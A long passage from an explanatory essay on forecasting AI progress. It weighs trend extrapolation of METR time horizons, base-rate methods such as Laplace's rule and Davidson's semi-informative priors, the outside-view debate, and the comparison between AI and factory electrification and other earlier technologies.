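After a year, the highest curve is less than 40% above the lowest. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a year of measurements could hardly distinguish the curves. Two years later, one curve implies that AI can complete tasks that take people a full day of work, and another implies tasks that take about five years of full-time work.

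In 2025 a computational physicist reviewed the model's code and objected that there was little evidence for the accelerating curve. The model also used a fixed 10% figure without allowing for uncertainty, although that figure had a large effect on the result. The starting horizon mattered surprisingly little. When someone reran the model with a start of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026.

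The modelers admitted several mistakes, paid the critic $500 for finding them, and agreed that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary. But they still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. They also argued that forecasters cannot leave out important factors just because nobody has measured them. Their revised model had median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030, and still gave a 25 to 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

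A forecast should include what the data leave out. Nobody has observed an AI attempting 100-year tasks, though, so the early forecast dates depend much more on an argument about difficulty than on AI's record. Such dates can also change quickly. After METR's report on Anthropic, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that an intelligence explosion in 2027 now seemed likely after all. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also considered superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, but warned that slight differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

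S-shaped curves can be just as sensitive. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models the history of AI as the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of the technology. This sum fitted the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 much better than a single exponential did. The paper concludes that the present wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A count of AI papers gave similar dates.

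A logistic curve grows fastest at its midpoint, halfway to its ceiling. Jin and colleagues' data ended before the midpoint they estimated for the current wave, so they had to infer the ceiling from less than half of the curve. METR avoids logistic curves for time horizons because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when growth shows no sign of slowing. In the table above, doubling the ceiling from 10 hours to 20 raises the 12-month figure only from 84 minutes to 89.

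Jin and colleagues also counted systems and papers rather than measuring what the systems could do. If a few companies build all the leading models, the number of well-known systems could level off even as those models keep improving. Jin and colleagues' own model can describe a new wave only after it has begun. They expect a breakthrough to start a fourth wave eventually but cannot say when, so their forecast that the singularity is not near assumes that the breakthrough will not come soon.

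### From scores to effects

Even a correct forecast of a score leaves its practical meaning uncertain. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over every job. Its tasks are mostly about software and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. The human completion times also come from people new to the task, and an employee who knows the project may finish much sooner. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

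Naam compared the benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since specialists work perhaps ten times as fast as the people METR hires.

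If the gap at OpenAI stayed at 33 times, it would simply delay the forecast by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and his adjustments are uncertain. If the gap keeps widening, though, adding a fixed delay to a benchmark forecast will not produce a reliable forecast about AI research.

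Effects on the wider economy also depend on what firms buy, how they reorganise their work and what the law allows. American firms' use of AI took eight months to rise by four percentage points. A time horizon that doubles every four months would have quadrupled over the same period.

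## Base rates: counting similar cases

To extend a trend line, a forecaster has to judge what drives AI progress and whether those drivers will continue. Someone who distrusts such judgements can ignore the details of AI and count similar cases instead. Forecasters call this reference class forecasting, or taking the outside view. It works well for railways because engineers have built hundreds of them, but nobody has built a human-level AI.

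### From textbooks to tramlines

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for DARPA, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two types of information. A publisher's knowledge of a new novel's author, style and plot is singular information, while her knowledge of how novels usually sell is distributional information, or a base rate. People rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

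Plans go wrong because setbacks that are each unlikely can together make a delay likely. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, storms or other setbacks. If ten independent setbacks each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 35%. Planners who consider the setbacks one by one find each unlikely and expect to finish on time. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking how long similar projects usually take, then moving the estimate towards that average. The estimate should move further when the outcome is less predictable.

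Kahneman learned the value of counting similar cases while on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

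Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, used records of past projects instead of the expert's memory. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. A planner with a $100 million budget for a railway should therefore expect to spend about $145 million, whatever is special about the route. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and planners first applied it to a tramline in Edinburgh.

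Cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. This helps reference class forecasting, because a past average is useful only if its causes persist. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and planners who deliberately understate costs to win approval, and both are likely to affect future railway projects.

Human-level AI has no record of closely similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky themselves gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no data on how similar cases turned out, so experts must rely on the details of the case. Flyvbjerg also accepts that his method may miss outcomes without precedent and that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. A forecaster who still wants a base rate for human-level AI must either find cases that resemble it more loosely or count the years of failed attempts.

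### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and started by assuming that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For AI, each year since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 can count as a trial, and every trial so far has failed.

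For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). The average chance of *n* + *m* failures is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next *m* trials all fail, given that *n* have failed already. This is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one success is:

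*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 70 years of failure to build human-level AI, the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The chance of success within the next 71 years is 50%.

Counting months instead of years barely changes the ten-year figure, which becomes 12.5%, but counting something other than time can change it a great deal. The growth rates in the table are based partly on *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy.

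| One trial is | Trials so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A doubling of all research done so far, growing 11% a year | 10.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| A doubling of computing power, twice a year from now on | about 70 | 20 | 22% |
| A doubling of computing power, every two years from now on | about 70 | 5 | 7% |
| One researcher's work for a year, with total research growing 11% a year | *N* (a large number) | 1.84 × *N* | 65% |

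Counting doublings of research gives the same answer as counting years unless growth speeds up or slows down, because steady growth produces the same number of doublings every decade. Davidson's figures imply about 59 doublings of the computing power behind the largest AI system between 1956 and 2020, or nearly one a year. Two a year for the next decade would multiply that computing power a millionfold, which would strain both budgets and electricity supplies. A forecaster who uses this method to avoid predicting AI's progress therefore still has to predict its supply of computing power.

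The last row reaches 65% because a growing field does most of its work late. At 11% growth a year, researchers would do nearly twice as much work in the next decade as in the previous seven. Davidson prefers to count percentage increases, partly because ideas may become harder to find as a field matures. If every researcher's year counted equally, a year's work today would have the same chance of producing AGI as a year's work by one of the handful of researchers in 1957.

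A commenter on Davidson's announcement, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, reached a similarly early date by counting the people who wonder when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of them live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen one should expect AI soon. But people who wondered about AI in 1970 could have argued the same way, and they would have been wrong. We cannot tell from the argument whether we are in their position or close to AI's arrival.

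### Davidson's alternative to Laplace

Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. His main objection to Laplace's rule is that its starting probabilities are far too high. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody should have believed this in 1956, since ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly, and these high starting probabilities still inflate the rule's estimate today.

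He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower chance of success in the first trial, 1/*N*. With his usual settings, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures becomes:

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Larger values describe a harder problem, because it takes *N* − 1 trials to reach an even chance of success. Davidson looked for a reasonable *N* in four reference classes. The last column of the table shows his formula's results for the next ten years.

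| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance in ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.3% to 8% |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4% |

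He considers the first class the most relevant and the conjectures the least relevant, although they have the best data. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on about 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. When he counted calendar years, this gave a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and the end of 2036.

The long record of failure hardly affects this result. If the annual chance starts at 1/300, the 64 years without success up to 2020 lower it only to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries should not be surprised by 64 years of failure. So a person who thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely needs a reason to have expected an extremely hard problem from the beginning, and cannot rely mainly on the failures so far.

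Davidson's central estimate rises to 8% when he counts research and 15% when he counts computing power, because both were growing unusually fast. Averaging over the methods, and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, though plausible settings give anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

One of his assumptions has already proved too low. To forecast computing power, he gave equal weight to two cases, in which the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million or $100 billion. GPT-4's training cost had passed $100 million by 2023. The $100 million case gave a probability of 11% and the $100 billion case gave 20%, so his 15% estimate should go up.

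The version based on calendar years has moved the other way, falling from 4% to 2.6% with ten years left instead of sixteen. The calculation considers only whether AGI exists yet, so ChatGPT and gold-medal results in mathematics, which came in the meantime, don't affect it. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI is, though he acknowledges that some people consider it the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were then far from AGI, but today it could make them too low.

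The model also gives every trial the same chance of success, although AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tried a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements. This lowered the chance of success in the early decades but slightly raised the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The chance by 2036 rose because he kept the chance of success within the first century fixed, so lowering it in the early years raised it in the later ones. He also made no assumption about how many achievements remained.

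A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the approach useless because a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning or sensible probability. Davidson's defence is that the trials are a way of spreading probability over the total time or effort AGI might take, so they need not be real events. Anyone with a view on that total could draw a similar curve without mentioning trials. This answers the complaint about meaning, but the value of 1/300 is still a judgement, and a reasonable person could change it by a factor of three or more.

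### Which cases are similar?

Any event belongs to many classes, and the base rate depends on which one a forecaster picks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a publisher could compare a new novel with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with hardback novels in general. A broad class contains more cases but they are less alike, while a narrow class may contain too few to include an outcome like the one that happens next.

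The publisher can at least look up the sales for all three classes to see which has given the most accurate predictions. People who forecast AI choose among classes that are much less alike.

Some people group AI with other new technologies. Most of these spread over decades and change jobs without abolishing work, which suggests that AI's effects will also be gradual. The comparison is little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

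Others count AGI as an ambitious research goal. Davidson lists 11 such goals that scientists achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Adding 75 years to 1956 gives 2031. But the list leaves out goals that scientists are still pursuing or have abandoned, so the true median must be longer. Davidson's more cautious figure of 1/300 partly corrects for this.

A failure rate for predictions of doom should count all such predictions, including those that came true or that people acted on. People who dismiss warnings about AI often compare them only with failed predictions, which makes the failure rate 100% by definition. In 1974, for example, two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. They were right about the chemistry, and governments restricted the gases. Predictions of human extinction pose a further problem, because nobody would be alive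 to record one that came true.

Finally, AI might belong with farming and industry, the two changes that most transformed how people live. The economist Robin Hanson has based a forecast on this class. Two such changes in roughly 10,000 years give an annual rate of 1 in 5,000. Davidson uses the same two events but gives more weight to periods of faster technological progress, and his upper limit is 1 in 130, almost forty times as high.

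### The dispute over the outside view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thinks most of these comparisons are analogies, not reference class forecasts. He calls a comparison an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. He argues that the experiments supporting the outside view asked people about similar cases, such as how late they would finish their Christmas shopping this year, given how late they had finished in other years. In his view, those results are no evidence for picking five historical events that had the same outcome and predicting that AI will have it too.

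By this test, Davidson's mathematical conjectures are only an analogy, because they resemble one another much more than any of them resembles AGI. His class of ambitious technologies may pass, but only because its members are so varied. That variety also explains the sixtyfold range in its estimates for the first year, from 1/3000 to 1/50.

Hanson defended broader comparisons in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that people can easily invent a theory of how an unprecedented event will unfold, and that nobody can test it until it is too late. Concepts and patterns that have held up in many familiar cases have at least passed some tests, so he thought we should rely on them especially when we know little. Yudkowsky thought a surface resemblance between two cases was weak evidence unless the same causes operated in both.

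Hanson's argument is a good one against confidence in detailed scenarios, but a weaker one for any particular reference class. A class made up of farming and industry has no track record as a forecasting tool either, and the same two cases have to be used both to find the pattern and to test it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists very different things he had heard people call by that name. The list includes using reference classes, extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve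 a reference class.

Kokotajlo's main worry is that people trust the other methods because of evidence for reference classes. Flyvbjerg's work on railways supports judging a railway project by similar ones, but it doesn't support ignoring a claim because it is weird. Kokotajlo likes reference classes and nearly everything else on the list, but he wants people to name the method they are using so that others can ask whether it suits the question.

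Yudkowsky predicted that this would fail because people would relabel whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. Another reader thought the term still marked a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. In the most detailed reply, a reader who had rarely found the term confusing suggested saying "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", since there are always several. He also feared that people who gave up crude comparisons would replace them with their own elaborate arguments, which might well be worse.

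He gave the example of the claim that AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect, which some people took as a sign that human-level AI was near. Researchers had made similar comparisons about the computers of the 1970s and again around 1990, and he thought this should have made people more suspicious of the new claim. Another commenter replied that at least one of the old comparisons was probably a quip meaning "pretty dumb". If so, it doesn't belong in the class, and removing it matters because there are so few cases.

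Kokotajlo's proposal would help with arguments like this one. "The outside view says AGI is far off" is hard to dispute, but if someone says "three earlier comparisons with insects were premature," readers can check all three.

### Revising a starting probability

Davidson presents his 8% as a starting point, to be revised in light of more specific evidence. The revision is easiest to calculate with odds, and a probability of 8% means odds of 8 to 92. Suppose a forecaster thinks that recent progress in AI is five times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not. Multiplying the odds by five gives 40 to 92, which is a probability of about 30%.

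The result still depends on the starting estimate. The same evidence raises Davidson's low figure from 1% to about 5%, and his high figure from 18% to 52%. The result also depends on how strong the evidence is. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts that benchmark scores show much progress towards AGI might replace the factor of five with 1.5, and would move from 8% to only 12%.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Davidson's 15% already includes rapid growth in computing power, so anyone who starts from it can't raise it just because companies are building huge data centres. They could still raise it if the systems trained there turned out to be more capable than they expected from that much computing power.

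## Comparing AI with electricity and other earlier technologies

People who compare AI with electricity usually rely on one earlier case, so they can't calculate a base rate. Their forecasts depend on why electricity spread as it did and whether the same causes apply to AI. The comparison gives good reason to expect that many firms will need years to profit from AI. It is weaker evidence about how many years, and it is little help in forecasting the effects of an AI that could do every job.

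### When a resemblance supports a forecast

The philosopher Mary Hesse analysed arguments of this kind in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She separated the similarities between two cases from the causal links within each case. A similarity supports a prediction only if it helped to cause the outcome in the old case. Suppose two houses both have blue doors and old wiring, and one burns down because of its wiring. Only the wiring is a reason to worry about the second house.

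The philosopher Paul Bartha developed this into a stricter test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). It requires anyone arguing from an analogy to state how the shared features led to the outcome in the old case, then check that nothing known about the new case would stop them from doing so again. If the second house has a device that cuts the current when a wire overheats, the analogy fails, however similar the houses are in other ways.

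The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials a practical way to use historical comparisons. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommended that officials separate what is known about a situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, then list how it resembles the precedent they have in mind and how it differs.

One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. That February an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza, and laboratories found a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that several hundred other recruits had caught it. With 1918 in mind, President Gerald Ford's advisers urged him to act, and in March he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme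 in December after some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated developed a paralysing illness called Guillain-Barré syndrome.

A list of the differences between 1976 and 1918 would have helped. Only one recruit had died, and nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base. Doctors in 1976 also had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the victims in 1918. The viruses were alike mainly in their surface proteins, which affect who is immune but can't be used to tell how deadly a strain is. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the government's advisory committee, asked what new evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. His colleagues did not pursue the question, but Neustadt and May thought officials should ask it about any plan based on presumptions.

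### Why electric factories took forty years

Electricity became the standard precedent for computers because of a puzzle about productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. Thomas Edison opened the first commercial central power station in the United States in New York in 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Yet in 1899, according to David (1990), electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

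David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electricity supplied just over 50% of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. After ten years, a factory gets about 10% more output from the same inputs if growth is 1% a year, and 63% more if it is 5%.

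In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. History News Network describes multistory buildings arranged around the engine, where every belt ran at the same speed. The first owners to adopt electricity often kept the shafts and belts and used an electric motor to drive each group of machines, which saved little.

The large savings came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on a single floor, in the order materials moved through the factory. The buildings could be lighter because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Workers could also shut down one department for repairs or changes while the others kept running.

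Owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, so scrapping them seldom paid, and power from central stations became much cheaper only after 1914. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper, adds that few architects and engineers knew how to design the new factories and that they learned by building them. The best electric factories appeared first in growing industries, such as tobacco and metal products, where firms were putting up new buildings anyway.

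Electricity does not explain the whole productivity surge of the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages rose to 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier. David and Wright think that higher wages gave employers another reason to reorganise work and keep reliable staff. David calculates that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration. His evidence compares whole industries, because records for individual factories are scarce. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which examines manufacturers in North Carolina, reports that the original forms from the manufacturing census were destroyed.

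### From dynamos to "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use this history in the best-known argument that AI will change society slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls even electricity and the internet "normal". By calling AI normal too, they mean that its effects may be profound, but that people should expect them to unfold over decades and should treat AI like other powerful technologies.

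Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. A better language model speeds up the first stage, but the last is usually the slowest. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing quickly, so they found it strange that their essay became more popular after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025.

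The arithmetic of bottlenecks shows how this can happen. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose an insurer spends a fifth of the time on each claim writing reports, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. The insurer would then handle claims about 1.22 times as fast, and even instant writing would raise this only to 1.25. To gain more, the insurer would have to change the inspections, approvals and negotiations that take up the other four-fifths of the time, just as factory owners had to change more than the engine to gain much from electricity.

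### Which causes of delay apply to AI

Electricity and AI are both general-purpose technologies, used across most of the economy. People who compare the two mention this likeness most often, but by Hesse's standard it is not enough, because wide use alone does not make gains slow. The causes that did delay the gains from electricity apply to AI unequally:

| Cause of the delay with electricity | Does it apply to AI? |
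|---|---|
| Old factories still worked | Partly: old software and procedures still work too, but replacing them seldom requires a new building |
| Large gains required a new layout | Probably: firms must decide again who does each task and who checks it |
| Cheap power came late | Much less: most firms already have computers and internet access |
| Few people could design the new factories | For now, though AI might provide some of the expertise |

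The third row is the most common objection to the comparison. An electricity company had to lay wires to each customer, but a software company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", since people can have access to a tool and hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

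Their example of the reasoning models also supports their critics. Use of these models rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically, so one product update removed an obstacle, the confusing menu of models, that had lasted for most of a year. No electricity company could have rearranged its customers' factories that quickly. But a hospital's rules on who may approve a diagnosis are a much larger obstacle, and OpenAI cannot change them with a product update.

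A more serious objection is that AI may do the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can already rewrite old programs and draft new procedures. If agents become good at this, firms will no longer have to wait for a generation of experts to learn by experience. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are outside the AI systems, so better systems will not remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also mention that OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so people were still doing much of the reorganising in 2025.

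They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. METR's finding that AI use had probably sped up Anthropic's research is therefore some evidence against their thesis. It is weak evidence so far, because an AI company has the staff, software and motive to reorganise quickly, and most hospitals and insurers do not.

AI's gains could take even longer to arrive than electricity's. Owners of steam-powered factories had to build new ones when the old ones wore out, but David noted that a firm's data and procedures do not wear out. A bank can keep running a forty-year-old payments program without ever having to replace it. New firms have no old systems to replace, so if the comparison with electricity holds, the largest gains from AI should appear first in young firms and growing industries.

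### Adoption so far

American firms are adopting AI faster than electricity spread through factories, though adoption looks slow beside the progress of the models. The four-point rise in eight months that the Census Bureau recorded amounts to about six percentage points a year. Electricity's share of factory power took twenty years to rise from under 5% to just over 50%, or a little more than two points a year.

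A firm counts as using AI even if it uses very little, whereas the figures for electricity measure how much of the work electricity did, so the two measures are not equivalent. The share of working hours is a closer match. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. By that measure, AI was about where electricity had been in 1899. The share has probably risen since, because the estimate predates the coding agents of 2026.

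Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and can change their tools easily. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled.

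Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Other possible explanations are that AI writes longer code to do the same job or that each release contains more improvements than before. The missing downloads make the last explanation less convincing, though people have limited time to try new software even when it is better.

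Critics can accept all of this evidence. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. She is right that gradual early effects don't establish continuity without a further argument. Slow adoption of today's AI is evidence about tools that people have to adapt to their work, and more capable systems might need much less adaptation.

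### What the two sides agree on

The two sides agree about the next few years. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within ten years, its effects will not be normal.

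They disagree about whether this could happen so soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the systems would have to learn from real-world use, which takes time. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The group's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. At a workshop in July 2025, some of them had spent two days looking for firm disagreements about the near future without finding any.

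This makes the adoption figures much less useful for deciding who is right, because both sides expect firms to adopt AI slowly until 2029. One reader of the statement asked a version of Alexander's question from 1976 about what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and the others said they were working on measures that would distinguish between the two futures. A useful measure might track how much practice an AI system needs before it can do an unfamiliar job reliably. If a few examples were enough, the slow feedback from the real world that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would matter much less.

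### Other precedents, other dates

Someone who accepts that AI's gains will come late still has to decide which earlier delay to use as a guide. Britain built its national electricity grid decades after Edison's first power station. Parliament set up a central board in 1926, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country adopting a mature technology need not repeat the pioneer's mistakes. With computers, about 25 years passed between the arrival of the microprocessor in about 1970 and the rise in American productivity growth in about 1995.

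Starting each interval in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, gives very different dates:

| Precedent | Length of delay | Same delay from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| American factories: first power station (1882) to productivity surge (about 1920) | 38 years | 2060 |
| Computers: microprocessor (about 1970) to productivity boom (about 1995) | 25 years | 2047 |
| British factories: central board (1926) to catching up with America (about 1938) | 12 years | 2034 |

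The starting year is just as arbitrary. A forecaster who starts from AlexNet in 2012 must move every date ten years earlier, so a delay as long as Britain's would have ended in 2024. The British case also shows that faster adoption doesn't always bring faster productivity growth. Productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate in the 1920s, even though electricity was spreading faster. David and Wright suggest that American employers gained more partly because they could hire many high-school graduates, who adapted easily to new routines.

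David and Wright themselves warned against forecasts of this kind. In 1999 they wrote that the history of the dynamo showed only that it was too early to be disappointed by computers, not that productivity had to surge or that computers would spread along the same curve. The modest form of David's comparison held up, since the productivity gains that Solow could not see in 1987 arrived within ten years. But the boom ended much sooner than enthusiasts had hoped.

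In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) agrees that electrification is a good precedent for AI, because studying it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers. He thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight: the computer boom, which raised productivity growth for only about ten years, and the long boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by radical new technologies.

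The computer boom shows that a technology's boost to growth can fade, so a few good years would not prove that AI had permanently raised growth. The postwar boom shows that productivity can grow quickly for other reasons, so economists should not automatically credit AI with the next surge. Following Krugman's advice makes a forecast less precise, which is reasonable when the precedents conflict.

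Precedents can mislead about the order of events as well as the dates. *Better Future through AI* (Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues, 2019) based its forecast on the personal computer and the web, which had both passed through four phases: common standards, ease of use, wide use by consumers, and finally a place in society's basic infrastructure. The paper predicted that AI would do the same, starting with standards that would let people connect separate systems for language, vision and speech. Instead, companies trained single models to handle text, images and sound, and ChatGPT reached consumers about two years before developers began to settle on a common way of connecting models to other software. The paper was right that ease of use would matter a great deal. But computers needed standards first because many firms made incompatible machines, a problem that did not affect a person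 typing a question into a chatbot.

Many comparisons don't look for causes. *What Past Computing Breakthroughs Teach Us About AI*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the past "a blueprint" and draws lessons from programmable computers, the internet, personal computers and open-source software. All four succeeded, so a reader can't learn from them how to recognise a technology that will fail. It would have been useful to include a failure, such as expert systems.

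### Displaced workers and displaced horses

The most hopeful comparisons concern jobs and living standards. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls history a helpful guide and argues from it that technology makes lives better. Townhall's *Free AI* (2026) recalls a forecast that automation would cause 15% unemployment and points out that there are now more jobs than before. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* describes how the sewing machine led to a garment industry that employed far more seamstresses, and adds that the number of bank tellers rose for decades after the cash machine arrived.

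These are real cases, and their causes are fairly clear. The sewing machine made clothes cheaper, so people bought more of them, and each machine still needed an operator. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and customers still wanted a person for anything complicated. In both industries, demand grew a great deal and the machine left part of the work to people. When phones took over more of the tellers' work, the number of tellers in the United States fell. The lesson therefore depends on whether the account stops in 2005 or continues to the present. A larger total number of jobs also doesn't show that the people who lost their jobs got the new ones.

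In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected human labour to become less important in production, as horses had in farming after the tractor arrived. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960.

The number of horses had grown while the railways spread, because people needed them to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. A forecaster in 1900 could have concluded from earlier machines that new ones create work for horses. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over nearly all the remaining work. Lower horse prices did not prevent this, because owners still had to feed their horses. If a horse costs $3 a day to keep and a tractor does the same work for $2, a farmer will choose the tractor even if the horse is free.

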